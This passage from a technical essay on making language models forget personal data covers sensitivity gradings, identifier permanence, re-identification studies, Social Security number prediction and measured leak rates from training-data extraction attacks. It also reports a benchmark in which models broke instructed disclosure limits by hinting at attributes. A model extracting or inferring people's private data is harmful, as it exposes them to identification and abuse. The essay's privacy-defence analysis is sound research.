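| Financial account number | Sensitive alone | Not listed | Sensitive with any code needed for access |
| Immigration status | Sensitive with identity | Not listed | Sensitive |
| Religious belief | Sensitive with identity | Special category | Sensitive |
| Trade union membership | Not among its examples | Special category | Sensitive |

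The lists differ partly because the labels have different legal effects. Article 9 restricts any kind of processing. The DHS label determines how employees store and send a file. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the label gives consumers the right to limit how a business uses and discloses the data. Nobody designed these lists to estimate what happens when a stranger obtains a value from a chatbot. The DHS and NIST gradings come closest, because both concern the consequences of a breach.

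The California regulations define "disproportionate effort", a phrase the EU's drafts leave undefined. Effort is disproportionate when it significantly outweighs the reasonably foreseeable impact on the consumer of not responding to a request, given the size of the business and its technical limitations. However, the regulations' worked examples concern requests to see or correct data, and a business that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests can't claim disproportionate effort.

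Article 9 does not list social security numbers, and the DHS examples omit union membership, so a developer who relied on either list alone would fail to prioritize some sensitive information. A cautious default is to use the highest grade that any list gives, in the spirit of NIST's override rule. However, a developer who adds enough lists will put nearly everything in the top class, which makes forgetting almost uniform again.

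None of these gradings gives ratios either. NIST's definitions imply that loss of life is worse than having to change a phone number, but not how many times worse. Jeon and colleagues do assign numbers, in consultation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They give gender a sensitivity of 0.2 and a social security number 1.0, a ratio of 5. That is still enough to favour method B in the earlier example, which assumed a ratio of 100.

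Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile with the official gradings. Jeon and colleagues give a phone number a sensitivity of 0.9 and a detailed address 0.7, yet changing a phone number is NIST's standard example of low harm. GPT-4o's score may reflect the use of phone numbers in scams and account recovery, but that should count as usability, where the phone number already has the maximum of 1.0.

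### How hard each value is to change

A payment card number is among the easiest identifiers to revoke. GOBankingRates' *Can Your Social Security Number Be Changed* calls cancelling a card relatively simple, and a cancelled number is of little use to a thief. Changing a phone number takes more effort, because the owner has to tell everyone who uses it. Changing an address means moving house, which people often do eventually, but seldom because of a leak.

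A social security number is much harder to change. The Social Security Administration's *Can I change my Social Security number?* gives five grounds for a different number:

1. Sequential numbers within a family are causing problems.
2. More than one person has or uses the same number.
3. A victim of identity theft has tried to repair the damage and is still at a disadvantage.
4. The holder faces harassment, abuse or danger to life.
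5. The holder has a documented religious or cultural objection to certain digits.

In April 2024, a leak of files apparently stolen from National Public Data, a background-check company, may have included hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. AARP's *Is it possible to get a new Social Security number?* explains that the Social Security Administration won't replace a number merely because a breach exposed it. Someone who learns of a leak early therefore gains little, because the agency requires evidence of misuse before it will issue a new one, and by then much of the harm has happened.

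Even a new Social Security number doesn't fully revoke the old one. According to the Social Security Administration's *Identity Theft and Your Social Security Number*, tax authorities, banks and credit reporting companies still have records under the old number, so the new one "won't guarantee you a fresh start". It can also create a new problem, because lenders see no credit history if the person's old credit record isn't linked to the new number.

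People can't replace a leaked date of birth. Fingerprints are also permanent, although a company that used a leaked fingerprint to unlock accounts could switch to another finger or a password. DNA is the extreme case because it lasts for life and relatives share parts of it, so a leak can affect people who never appeared in the data, including some not yet born.

Official categories sometimes group easily changed identifiers with permanent ones. The National Archives lists both account passwords and a mother's maiden name as authentication information, though someone can change a password in a minute and the maiden name stays the same for life. NIST notes that place of birth can seem like harmless background information but becomes sensitive when a website uses it for password recovery.

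Jeon and colleagues' permanency scores follow the ordering only loosely. Date of birth, social security number, passport number and driver's licence number all get 1.0, although passports expire and their replacements can have new numbers. All three kinds of address information get 0.9. A phone number gets 0.8 and gender 0.6, which implies that a phone number is more permanent than gender. The scores range only from 0.6 to 1.0, which is narrow given how much more permanent DNA is than a replaceable card.

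### Harm over time

A simple model makes permanence comparable with sensitivity. Let $s$ be the harm per year while an exposed value remains valid, and let $\lambda$ be its turnover, the constant rate at which values of that type change. The probability that a value is still valid after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The expected harm over a horizon of $T$ years is then the sensitivity times the expected time that the value stays valid:

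$$H = s \int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = s\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}.$$

For a value that never changes, $\lambda = 0$ and $H = sT$. At a turnover rate of $\lambda = 0.3$ per year, about a quarter of values change each year. Over ten years, such a value is valid for about 3.2 years on average, compared with all 10 for a fixed value. These rates are illustrative rather than measured.

A fixed value therefore deserves about three times the priority of an equally sensitive one that turns over at 0.3 a year. This can reverse a ranking. If an exposed card number did 3 units of harm a year and a date of birth did 1, the card number would do 9.5 units over ten years and the date of birth 10. But sensitivity can differ by much more than a factor of three, and because the model multiplies sensitivity by permanence, a permanent value that does no harm still scores zero.

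The fixed value's advantage grows with the horizon $T$, from 1.2 to 1 over one year to 3.2 to 1 over ten and 15 to 1 over fifty. Setting $T$ to the period for which a company offers the model would be a mistake, because retiring the model prevents new extractions but doesn't take a value back from someone who has already extracted it.

Permanence matters more than the basic formula suggests, because values in training data are often old. If a web page was five years old when someone extracted a value from the model, a value with a turnover of 0.3 has a 22% chance of still being valid. Its expected valid time over the next ten years falls to 0.7 years, so a fixed value is expected to stay valid 14 times as long, up from about 3 times. This probably overstates the decline, because turnover varies between people. Someone who has lived in the same house for five years is less likely to move next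 year than the average person.

Owners can also react: if cardholders notice fraud and cancel after a month on average, this adds 12 per year to the turnover rate, and the exposed number stays valid for only about a month. Early detection has no comparable benefit for a social security number. But owners can't easily notice leaks from language models, because they don't see what other people ask a chatbot. A cardholder may find the fraud on a bank statement, while the owner of a leaked phone number only gets more unwanted calls.

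The formula works best for credentials, which are dangerous while they are valid, and less well for facts about a person's life. A conviction or a psychiatric diagnosis can damage someone years after the sentence or the illness has ended, so $\lambda$ should then be the rate at which other people stop caring about the fact, not the rate at which it stops being true. Some harm also happens all at once, as when an employer rejects an applicant after learning that they have epilepsy. A single figure describes that harm more accurately than an annual rate.

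### A patient, an address and an undercover officer

Jeon and colleagues give a name a sensitivity of 0.3, which is reasonable for most names on most web pages. But a name on a clinic's patient list reveals that the person sought treatment, which brings it close to the health data in Article 9. DHS also takes context into account when it judges lists of names. It treats the names of employees with poor performance ratings and of undocumented immigrants awaiting deportation proceedings as sensitive, but not the names of people who attended a public meeting.

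The developer should score a patient's entry in a clinic's list as health information and make the model forget the association between the person and the clinic. Software that searches training text for types of identifier could easily miss this association, because the passage may contain only names under a heading. The association is also more permanent than it looks, because changing doctors doesn't alter the fact that the patient visited the clinic.

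A stalking victim's address needs a higher score because of who lives there. NIST imagines three lists with identical fields, such as name, address and phone number. Scoring each attribute on its own would give all three lists the same score, but NIST says a list of newsletter subscribers would probably merit a low level, a list of people who have filed for retirement benefits a moderate one, and a list of undercover police officers a high one.

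Being in danger changes how permanent a person's identifiers are, as well as how sensitive. A stalking victim can qualify for a new Social Security number when most people can't. But the Social Security Administration warns such applicants that the change may affect their dealings with employers and government agencies, and that their medical, financial and employment records will remain under the old number. The turnover rate doesn't measure these difficulties.

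A developer could learn who is in danger by letting people request priority on the deletion form. The developer wouldn't need to ask for the documentary evidence that the Social Security Administration requires, since a few unnecessary priority requests do little harm. The developer should store the priority but not the reason, because a file of everyone who reported a stalker would be more dangerous than most of what is in the model.

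The value itself can also determine the harm. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, give the example of occupation, which poses minimal risk when the value is "teacher" and deserves the highest sensitivity when it is "undercover police officer". They built a benchmark of 50 invented social media users, each with 28 attributes, to measure how much an AI system can infer from public posts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the profiles and gave every value a sensitivity from 1 (public) to 5 (highly sensitive). The exposure score is

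$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where $s_j$ is the sensitivity of a leaked attribute and $g_j$, between 0 and 1, measures how precisely the system inferred it. Naming the right city earns part of the credit for an address, and a wrong answer earns none.

This shows that a developer can score individual values at scale, but the benchmark gives only weak evidence that doing so changes conclusions. In the main comparison, six systems rank in the same order whether Peng and colleagues count correct answers, measure precision alone or add the sensitivity weights. Removing the step that verifies evidence does make the measures disagree. The share of correct answers rises from 0.71 to 0.74, while precision alone falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and the exposure score falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The weights therefore widen a disagreement that precision alone already shows. The invented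 users may also be too ordinary to test this, since the argument for value-dependent scores rests on rare cases.

Forgetting dangerous values more strongly than others can help reveal them. If a model gives the occupations of a town's residents but refuses for one of them, the refusal is a clue. The same would happen if a developer removed minority sexual orientations but left heterosexuality in place. The value should therefore influence how thoroughly the developer removes an item and tests the removal, but the model's visible behaviour should be the same as for people who are not in its training data.

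### Contextual integrity

These cases suggest a deeper objection to scoring attributes. Peng and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which argues that privacy depends on whether information flow follows the norms of the setting the information came from. If a patient tells a doctor about their depression and the doctor tells a specialist, both flows are appropriate. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, that breaks the norms of medicine, although the information is the same. On this view, no one can say how sensitive a diagnosis is without specifying who is passing it to whom, about whom and on what terms.

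The objection is right about attributes in general, but extraction from a public language model removes much of the variation it relies on. The sender is always the model, the recipient could be anyone with access, and no confidentiality terms bind that person. The developer therefore has to estimate the harm when an arbitrary stranger, rather than a specialist, obtains a patient's diagnosis, and the type of information predicts that harm fairly well. It is a weaker predictor for a model that only a hospital's staff can use, because many flows of medical information are appropriate there.

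How personal information became available still matters, even when the recipient could be anyone. The National Archives calls an unlisted home address potentially sensitive but a business card not sensitive, and Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A developer can often tell something about how the information became available from the source page, because a staff directory, a court record and a hacked database look different.

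Developers should treat an attribute score as a default and override it when the value, the person or the context gives a reason to. Raising a score should need little evidence, because a mistake only causes some extra forgetting. Lowering one should need more, because a mistake can harm the person the data identifies. For example, a developer might lower the score of a phone number because it appeared on a public page, only to find that the page was part of a harassment campaign against the number's owner.

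Overrides only partly address the objection. Under contextual integrity, an inappropriate flow is wrong even when it hurts nobody. If a stranger gets a private letter out of a model, finds it dull and forgets it, the author has suffered little or no harm but may still have a complaint. A harm score gives that letter almost no weight. Someone who thinks privacy is about appropriate flow would accept the scores as a way to decide what to remove first, but not as a measure of the wrong done.

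## Identifiability and linkability: why combinations matter

A leaked diagnosis harms a patient only if someone can work out whose diagnosis it is. That depends on identifiability and on linkability, which is how easily someone can connect a value to other records about the same person. Both change with what else an attacker knows, so neither is a fixed property of an attribute.

### Counting bits

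The fewer people share a value, the better it identifies each of them. If a share $p$ of the population has the value, its information content in bits is

$$I = -\log_2 p.$$

Each bit of information about a person halves the number of people it could describe. Gender carries about 1 bit, because each of its two common values describes about half the population. A rare value carries more information than a common value of the same attribute. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) uses tongue rolling as an example. If 75% of people can roll their tongue, learning that someone can do it gives 0.4 bits, and learning that they can't gives 2 bits.

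The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) estimates that the country had about 342 million residents in July 2025. Singling out one of them takes $\log_2(342{,}000{,}000) \approx 28.3$ bits. Three ordinary attributes seem to supply more than that:

- Gender has two common values, which gives 1 bit.
- Date of birth has about 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible values, which gives 14.8 bits.
- ZIP code had 33,233 areas in the 2000 census, which gives 15.0 bits.

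The total is 30.8 bits if people are spread evenly over all dates and ZIP codes and the attributes are independent. An attribute carries the most information on average when all its values are equally common, but ZIP codes differ widely in population. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the actual average for a ZIP code at 13.8 bits. Its figure for date of birth is 14.9 bits, slightly higher than the one above because it includes ages up to 92, and its total is 29.7 bits. Even this is a little too high because the attributes are correlated. For example, the ZIP code of a retirement community already reveals a lot about a resident's age.

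An average also hides large differences between people. In a population of 340 million, a ZIP code with 2,000 residents carries 17.4 bits and one with 65,000 carries 12.4. Both would get the same score in a table with one identifiability score for "postcode".

Having 28.3 bits doesn't guarantee that a description fits only one person. It means that there are as many possible combinations as people, but some combinations will have several people and others none. If a share $p$ of $n$ people fits a description, the probability that a given person is the only one is

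$$\xi = (1-p)^{n-1} \approx e^{-np}.$$

With exactly 28.3 bits, $np = 1$ and the probability that a person is unique is 37%. Reaching 95% takes about 4 more bits. Cook's 29.7 bits would make about 68% of people unique if all combinations were equally common.

### How many people are unique

The best-known estimate comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which found that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together were likely to identify 87% of the US population. The figure fell to 53% when the ZIP code was replaced with the town, and to 18% with the county.

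Sweeney used 1990 census summary tables that gave the number of residents in each ZIP code by age group. She compared each count with the number of possible combinations of gender and birth date for that age group. People aged 19 to 24, for example, have 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none of them.

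This rule overstates how many people are unique when a group has almost as many people as possible combinations. If 4,000 people are spread at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them have a combination to themselves.

*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used 2000 census data on residents' gender and single year of age, and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If $n$ people share a gender, birth year and area, each has a $(364/365)^{n-1}$ chance of sharing a birthday with no one else in the group. Applying this across the country, Golle found that 63.3% of people were unique by ZIP code, gender and full date of birth, and 14.8% when county replaced ZIP code.

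Golle's method gave 61% for 1990, so population changes don't explain the gap with Sweeney's 87%. He didn't know enough about her methods to explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 ZIP code data was too coarse. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference. In crowded areas, though, the rule undercounts, because it treats nobody as unique even when some people are. That may be why the two county estimates are fairly close.

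The lower figure is the better one to use, and it still means that three harmless-looking attributes single out most Americans. Golle's breakdown is more useful to a developer than either overall figure. With the year and month of birth instead of the full date, only 4.2% of people were unique within their ZIP code, and with the year alone, 0.2%. The median person under 50 shared a gender, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 people. Privacy researchers call someone hidden in a group of $k$ indistinguishable people *k-anonymous*. For a group of 200, Golle's formula gives each person a 58% chance of being unique once the exact birthday is added.

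A birthday without the year reveals little about a stranger on its own, and it carries the same 8.5 bits of information in every context. Adding it to gender alone barely helps an attacker identify someone, but adding it to gender, ZIP code and birth year is often enough to single the person out. Any score that adds up the identifiability of separate attributes will miss this dependence on what the attacker already knows.

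People who aren't unique may still have little protection. Golle found that 43.6% of people shared their full date of birth, gender and county with at most four others.

### From a unique record to a name

To put a name to a unique record, an attacker needs another source that contains both the name and the same attributes. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It listed each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender, and hospital data released without names often included the last three. She used this kind of match to find the medical record of William Weld, the former governor of Massachusetts.

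*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test of such matching on 579 volunteers in a public DNA project who had given their ZIP code, date of birth and gender. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches. The success rate is lower than the share of people with a unique combination of these three details, presumably because public records don't cover everyone.

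Some statisticians object that an attacker who finds a match can't be sure it is the right person, since somebody missing from the data might fit equally well. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated how much doubt this leaves. If three people fit a description, a match is right one time in three. Averaging over the possible numbers of people who fit gives the probability that a match is correct:

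$$\kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}.$$

They estimated $p$ with a statistical model that accounts for correlations between attributes. Weld's three attributes had a 58% chance of being unique, but a 77% chance of leading to the right person. If the record had also said he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

Rocher and colleagues found that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The objection about missing people therefore has some force for three attributes but almost none for 15. A biography or a long series of forum posts can easily contain 15 facts about a person, and making a language model forget one of them would hardly affect how identifiable that person is.

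Identifiability also depends on what the attacker already knows. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* argues that finding a particular person's medical record is easier than finding out who a particular record belongs to. The attacker usually has a target in mind and knows something about them. People who ask a chatbot about an ex-partner or a job applicant are in the same position and start with most of the 28.3 bits.

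### Predicting social security numbers

Combinations of details can reveal the value of an identifier as well as its owner. Older US social security numbers are a partial exception to the claim, in an unlearning paper cited earlier, that nobody can infer a social insurance number from a birthday.

Until 2011, the first three digits of a US Social Security number depended on the state where a person applied, the next two followed a published order, and the last four ran in sequence. From 1989, a national programme combined the application with birth registration, so most babies got their numbers soon after birth. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) realised that babies born in the same state on nearby days would therefore have similar numbers.

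They tested this on a public file that lists deceased people's Social Security numbers, the states where they applied for them, and their dates of birth. To predict someone's first five digits, they took the most common first five digits among people born in the same state at about the same time. They then estimated the last four digits from the trend in those people's numbers.

On more than half a million records, the method guessed the first five digits correctly on its first try for 44% of people born from 1989 to 2003 and 7% of those born from 1973 to 1988. With up to 1,000 guesses, it found the whole number for 8.5% of the younger group and 0.8% of the older one. The method was most accurate in states with few births. It got the first five digits right for 90% of people born in Vermont in 1995 but 2% of those born in California in 1980.

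A nine-digit Social Security number has about 30 bits of uncertainty, and for some states the birth data reduced this to 11. The method also worked on living people. Acquisti and Gross took birth data from the social network profiles of 621 students, most of whom were born in populous states before the 1989 change, and correctly predicted the first five digits for 6.3% of them.

The Social Security Administration began assigning Social Security numbers at random on June 25, 2011, but according to its *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, people who already had a number kept it. The most predictable numbers belong to people born between 1989 and mid-2011, who are now roughly 15 to 37 years old.

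For these people, the last four digits of a Social Security number are the hardest part to guess. Acquisti and Gross criticise laws that hide the first five digits but leave the last four in public documents. A developer who makes a model forget only part of a number should therefore start with the last four. A model that gets only the first five right may be predicting them from a birth date and a state, so that result alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

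### Values that join records

A social security number is both highly identifying and highly linkable, but an identifier can be high in one property and low in the other. A fingerprint identifies one person, yet a stranger with a copy can look it up in very few databases. A username may reveal nothing about its owner and still link everything that person has posted under it.

A value can link records even if it is unreadable. *Building Application-Related Patient Identifiers* proposes running social security numbers through a hash function, which turns each one into a code that hides the digits. The code is always the same for the same person, so hospitals can still use it to join that person's records. Replacing a real identifier with a consistent pseudonym in training data likewise leaves the person's records linkable.

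Common names are unreliable for linking records across databases. Dozens of people share the name of one contributor to American Scientist (2014), and a program that matched records by name alone would treat them all as one person. But most people type a name when they want to find out about someone, and they can usually pick out the right person by a town, an employer or a photograph. A low linkability score for names is therefore reasonable if the threat is an attacker merging databases, but much too low if it is a curious neighbour searching for someone.

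An attacker can also link data in a chain. *New threats to health data privacy* simulates an attack that starts with a woman's gender, birthday and location. The attacker uses these to find her name, address and phone number in public records, then uses her name to find her social network profiles. With the details in those profiles, the attacker can recognise her in hospital data published without names. A model that leaked only her birthday and town would have supplied most of the starting information.

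Linkability depends on databases that the developer doesn't control. If a new people-search site lets anyone look up phone numbers, the phone numbers in a model become more linkable even though the model hasn't changed.

### Risk belongs to the association

The driver with epilepsy is at risk only because someone can connect the name with the diagnosis. An employer who saw only one of the two would learn nothing new about anyone.

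Suppose that 1% of people have epilepsy. An employer who knows only an applicant's name should estimate a 1% chance that the applicant has it. Learning that a model's training data mentions epilepsy doesn't change that. If the model connects the diagnosis to the name and nobody else has that name, the probability rises to nearly 100%, assuming the link is correct. If 12 people share the name and the employer can't tell which of them the diagnosis refers to, it rises only to about 9%. Adding a town or an age would then remove most of the remaining doubt.

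Scores for single attributes can't represent this, however carefully someone sets them. If $R$ is the risk from leaking a set of values, then

$$R(\text{name}, \text{diagnosis}) > R(\text{name}) + R(\text{diagnosis}),$$

and the two terms on the right can both be close to zero. Jeon and colleagues' index accordingly scores some combinations as well as single attributes.

Risk generally comes from the association between pieces of information, but a highly linkable value is dangerous even if the model reveals nothing else. For example, an attacker who has only a social security number can use it to find the person's name in other databases.

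### Forgetting the name, the value or the link

A developer who wants to break a harmful association can make the model forget the name, the value or the link between them.

Forgetting the name is usually the worst choice. It affects everyone who shares the name, as OpenAI's filter on "David Mayer" did, and it may not protect the person concerned. If the model can still reveal that the head teacher of a certain village school has epilepsy, anyone who knows who runs the school can learn that person's diagnosis.

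Forgetting the value works well for numbers that belong to one person and have no other use, such as social security, passport and bank account numbers. It is also safer than removing only the link between the number and its owner. A model without that link might still produce the number when someone asks for examples, and the number alone is enough to look the owner up. Forgetting the value doesn't work for a diagnosis such as epilepsy, because many users need to ask about the condition.

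For shared values, such as diagnoses, religions and employers, the developer should remove the link between the person and the value. This is hard because the link can be followed in more than one direction. A model that no longer answers "What illness does this person have?" may still answer "Who in this village has epilepsy?"

Combinations of quasi-identifiers, attributes that rarely identify anyone alone, give the developer more choice about what to forget. Removing any one of them enlarges the group of people who match, so the developer can pick the one that enlarges it most for the least loss of usefulness. On Golle's figures, forgetting the day and month of birth would reduce the share of unique people from 63.3% to 0.2% while keeping the year, which users need to estimate someone's age. With fifteen attributes there may be no such easy choice, and it then makes more sense to keep the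 harmless facts and remove the link to the harmful one.

### Estimating how many people fit a description

These choices require an estimate of $k$, the number of people who fit what a passage reveals. Census tables can supply it for age, gender and ZIP code, but not for a forum post by a mother who works in technology and owns her house. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, built a method called BRANCH that uses a language model to estimate $k$ for ordinary text:

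1. The model puts the personal details in the text into an order that makes statistics easy to find. The share of technology workers who are women, for example, is easier to find than the share of women who work in technology.
2. It decides which details depend on which others.
3. It turns each detail into a question about a percentage, such as what share of a town's technology workers are mothers, and estimates the answer.
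4. A program multiplies the percentages by the population to get $k$.

If a text fits $k$ people, an attacker still needs $\log_2 k$ bits to identify the right one. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 people and none for a single person.

Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which human annotators had worked out $k$ from published statistics. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, BRANCH's estimates were within a factor of five of the annotators' values 72.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% when the same model reasoned step by step without BRANCH's structure. The average error with BRANCH was about 2 bits, or a factor of four.

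About a quarter of the errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning came from treating related details as independent. For a post by an autistic person with social anxiety, o3-mini used a rate of 10% for social anxiety, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%. This makes the group look five times smaller than it is. Overestimating $k$, the number of people who fit a text, is more dangerous than underestimating it because it makes a risky text look safe. In one case, step-by-step reasoning estimated that 2.5 million people fitted a text that only one person did. BRANCH made serious overestimates in 12% of cases, compared with 28% for step-by-step reasoning.

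A developer could run such a method on every passage in the forget set, with and without each detail, to see how much each one narrows the group. Zheng and colleagues designed it for people deciding what to post, so this would be a new use. A fivefold error makes little practical difference when a description fits 10,000 people rather than 50,000, but it matters a great deal when the description fits one person rather than five. Running the method several times helps to find unreliable estimates. With GPT-4o, estimates that varied little between runs were right 86% of the time, and those that varied a lot were right 49%.

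The risk to a person depends on more than $k$. If a description fits all 200 names on a clinic's patient list, $k$ is 200 and the attacker can't tell which patient it describes, but still knows that every one of them sought treatment. A $k$ of 1 means only that someone who already knows these facts about a person could recognise them. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a post about a private event might identify its writer to a close friend and to nobody else.

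### Attributes that a model can infer

A model may be able to infer a fact it no longer stores. If it has forgotten where someone works but still stores their posts complaining about marking essays and parents' evenings, it can infer that they are probably a teacher.

Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal attributes from public text, and the newer systems in Peng and colleagues' benchmark did the same for invented social media users. Cruder methods could do some of this years earlier. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues predicted income from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. Such predictions are useful to an advertiser, but they explain less than a fifth of the variation in income between people, so they reveal little about any one person's salary.

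Models also reveal attributes indirectly, even when told not to disclose them. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave eleven models invented profiles and limited how precisely they could mention a birthplace, age, ethnicity or occupation. The models broke these limits in about 10% of cases according to one of two AI judges, and 14% according to the other. In 82% of the violations, the answer didn't state the attribute but included facts a reader could infer it from. One model, told to keep a special-education teacher's occupation secret, described the person as a designer of individualised education programmes.

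Readers had to infer the attribute in 94% of the violations for age and geography, but 87% of the violations for race and ethnicity stated the exact value. A search for the exact value missed more than 80% of all violations.

The models in this experiment had the private fact in their context, so the experiment didn't test unlearning. A model that has forgotten someone's occupation can't leak it this way, but it can still repeat the duties that reveal it. The result is a good reason to distrust any claim of successful forgetting based on the absence of an exact string.

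The usual definition of unlearning allows a model to infer forgotten information from the remaining data, because a model retrained without the forget set could do the same. But the harm to the person concerned can be much the same whether the model infers the information or recalls it.

Inference therefore reduces the benefit of forgetting. Let $h$ be the harm if an attacker learns a value, $p$ the probability that they can get it from the model now, and $g$ the probability that they could still get it by inference after the model has forgotten it. Forgetting then avoids an expected harm of

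$$h\,(p - g).$$

If a first name reveals someone's gender 95% of the time, making the model forget the gender but not the name can lower the probability of a correct answer by at most 5 percentage points. For a bank account number, the chance $g$ of guessing it from other facts is practically zero, so forgetting brings the full benefit. This strengthens the case for forgetting identifying numbers, which already rank high for harm. Forgetting occupations, places and ages is less worthwhile unless the developer also removes the facts that reveal them, which makes the model even less useful.

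Some of those facts may be about other people. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) used the contacts of a social network's members to predict which non-members knew each other. The non-members had given the network no data that it could delete at their request. Similarly, even if a developer removed every passage a person wrote, it could still be possible to deduce that person's employer or illness from what friends and relatives posted.

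## How often each identifier leaks and how well it is removed

Types of identifiers differ in how easily someone can extract them, how much harm follows, and how well forgetting removes them. Researchers have measured leakage and removal for only a few types, mainly email addresses, phone numbers and URLs.

### Leak rates by type

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* attacked seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The test passages came from Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, and contained 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. The researchers gave each model the 200 tokens before each identifier and counted a leak only if the model produced the identifier exactly.

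The researchers concluded that handles leak at far higher rates than emails, and emails at higher rates than phone numbers. They think this is because handles often appear several times in a passage, next to a username or a mention, while phone numbers are sparser and less consistently formatted.

However, this ranking comes from raw counts, and the three sets differ in size. GPT-J leaked 1,020 handles, 726 emails and 495 phone numbers, but the researchers had attacked three times as many handles as phone numbers. Dividing each count by the number of items attacked changes the order:

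| Model | Handles | Emails | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Phone numbers have the highest rate in five of the seven models, and handles in none.

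The researchers' order holds when the attacker translates the passage. They translated passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and a web search for a sample of the translations found no copies that the models could have trained on. As a share of the items attacked, handles leaked most and phone numbers least in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and language. With French prompts, GPT-J leaked 4.7% of the handles, 2.6% of the emails and 0.6% of the phone numbers.

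The model's recall of phone numbers seems to depend more on the exact wording of the passage than its recall of other identifiers does. A handle or an email address often resembles a name, and names stay the same in translation, so the model may be able to rebuild it from the name, which it can't do with a phone number.

Some of the differences come from how often the model writes an identifier at all. Qwen2.5 7B leaked 54 phone numbers with French prompts and 10 with German ones, but it wrote 2,443 phone numbers in total with the French prompts and only 468 with the German ones. About 2% were correct in both languages.

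Ruzzetti and colleagues found a different ranking when they attacked GPT-J before editing it. With 200-token prompts, it leaked 537 of 3,333 emails (16.1%), 161 of 4,503 phone numbers (3.6%) and 168 of 4,550 URLs (3.7%). They included URLs because URLs can contain login details or session codes. Emails leaked at more than four times the rate of phone numbers, but the emails came from the Enron collection and the other two types from Pile-CC, so the source of the text may explain the gap as well as the type of identifier does.

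The phone number results give good reason for doubt, because GPT-J leaked 3.6% of the numbers in this experiment and 16.5% in the cross-lingual study, although both used Pile-CC and 200-token prompts. Those two rates differ about as much as the rates for emails and phone numbers do in Ruzzetti and colleagues' results. For a third sample, *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) searched 15,000 passages that an older model had memorised and found that Llama-3-8B could reproduce 205 of 1,631 email addresses but none of 357 phone numbers.

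The order also depends on what the attacker knows. Most people who look someone up know the person's name but not the 200 tokens that preceded the phone number on a web page. When Ruzzetti and colleagues prompted GPT-J with only a name, their best prompt extracted 68 email addresses, and none of their four prompts extracted a phone number.

An attacker who doesn't care whose details they get can extract more phone numbers than email addresses. Luo and colleagues asked a 13-billion-parameter model, in 32 languages, for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers. It gave 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses. The success rate was just under 0.3% for both types, so the model apparently gave more real phone numbers because it produced more candidates. The phone prompts ended in a country code, which made the model more likely to continue with digits.

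### How much of this is guessing

Some of these leaks may be guesses, since Luo and colleagues recovered almost nothing when the prompts contained little of the answer. Even including prompts that contained more of it, their largest model completed only 1.08% of emails and 0.23% of phone numbers. Half of the 118 phone numbers were French, which they attribute to pages that list many nearly identical numbers.

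Another 16,826 samples contained email addresses that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap between prompt and answer, the model recovered these addresses about as often as addresses from the training data. It can't have memorised the unseen addresses, so it must have guessed them, and it could have guessed most of the others in the same way. When the prompt contained a name but no surrounding passage, about 80% of the addresses recovered combined a username close to the person's name with a common public domain, mainly Gmail.

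It is less clear how far this applies to the 537 emails that GPT-J leaked. Luo and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-J with Enron emails and found the same tendency, with an average overlap of 77% for correct completions and 55% for the rest. But they didn't report how often GPT-J succeeded when the overlap was low, so some of its completions could still have come from memory.

Forgetting a value prevents only $h(p-g)$ of harm, where $p$ is the chance of extracting the value now and $g$ is the chance of inferring it afterwards, so forgetting achieves less when the model can guess the value. For an email address of the form firstname.lastname, $g$ may be almost as large as $p$. The model can also guess a phone number that differs by one digit from a fax number if the attacker supplies the fax number, but the attacker could make the same guess without the model.

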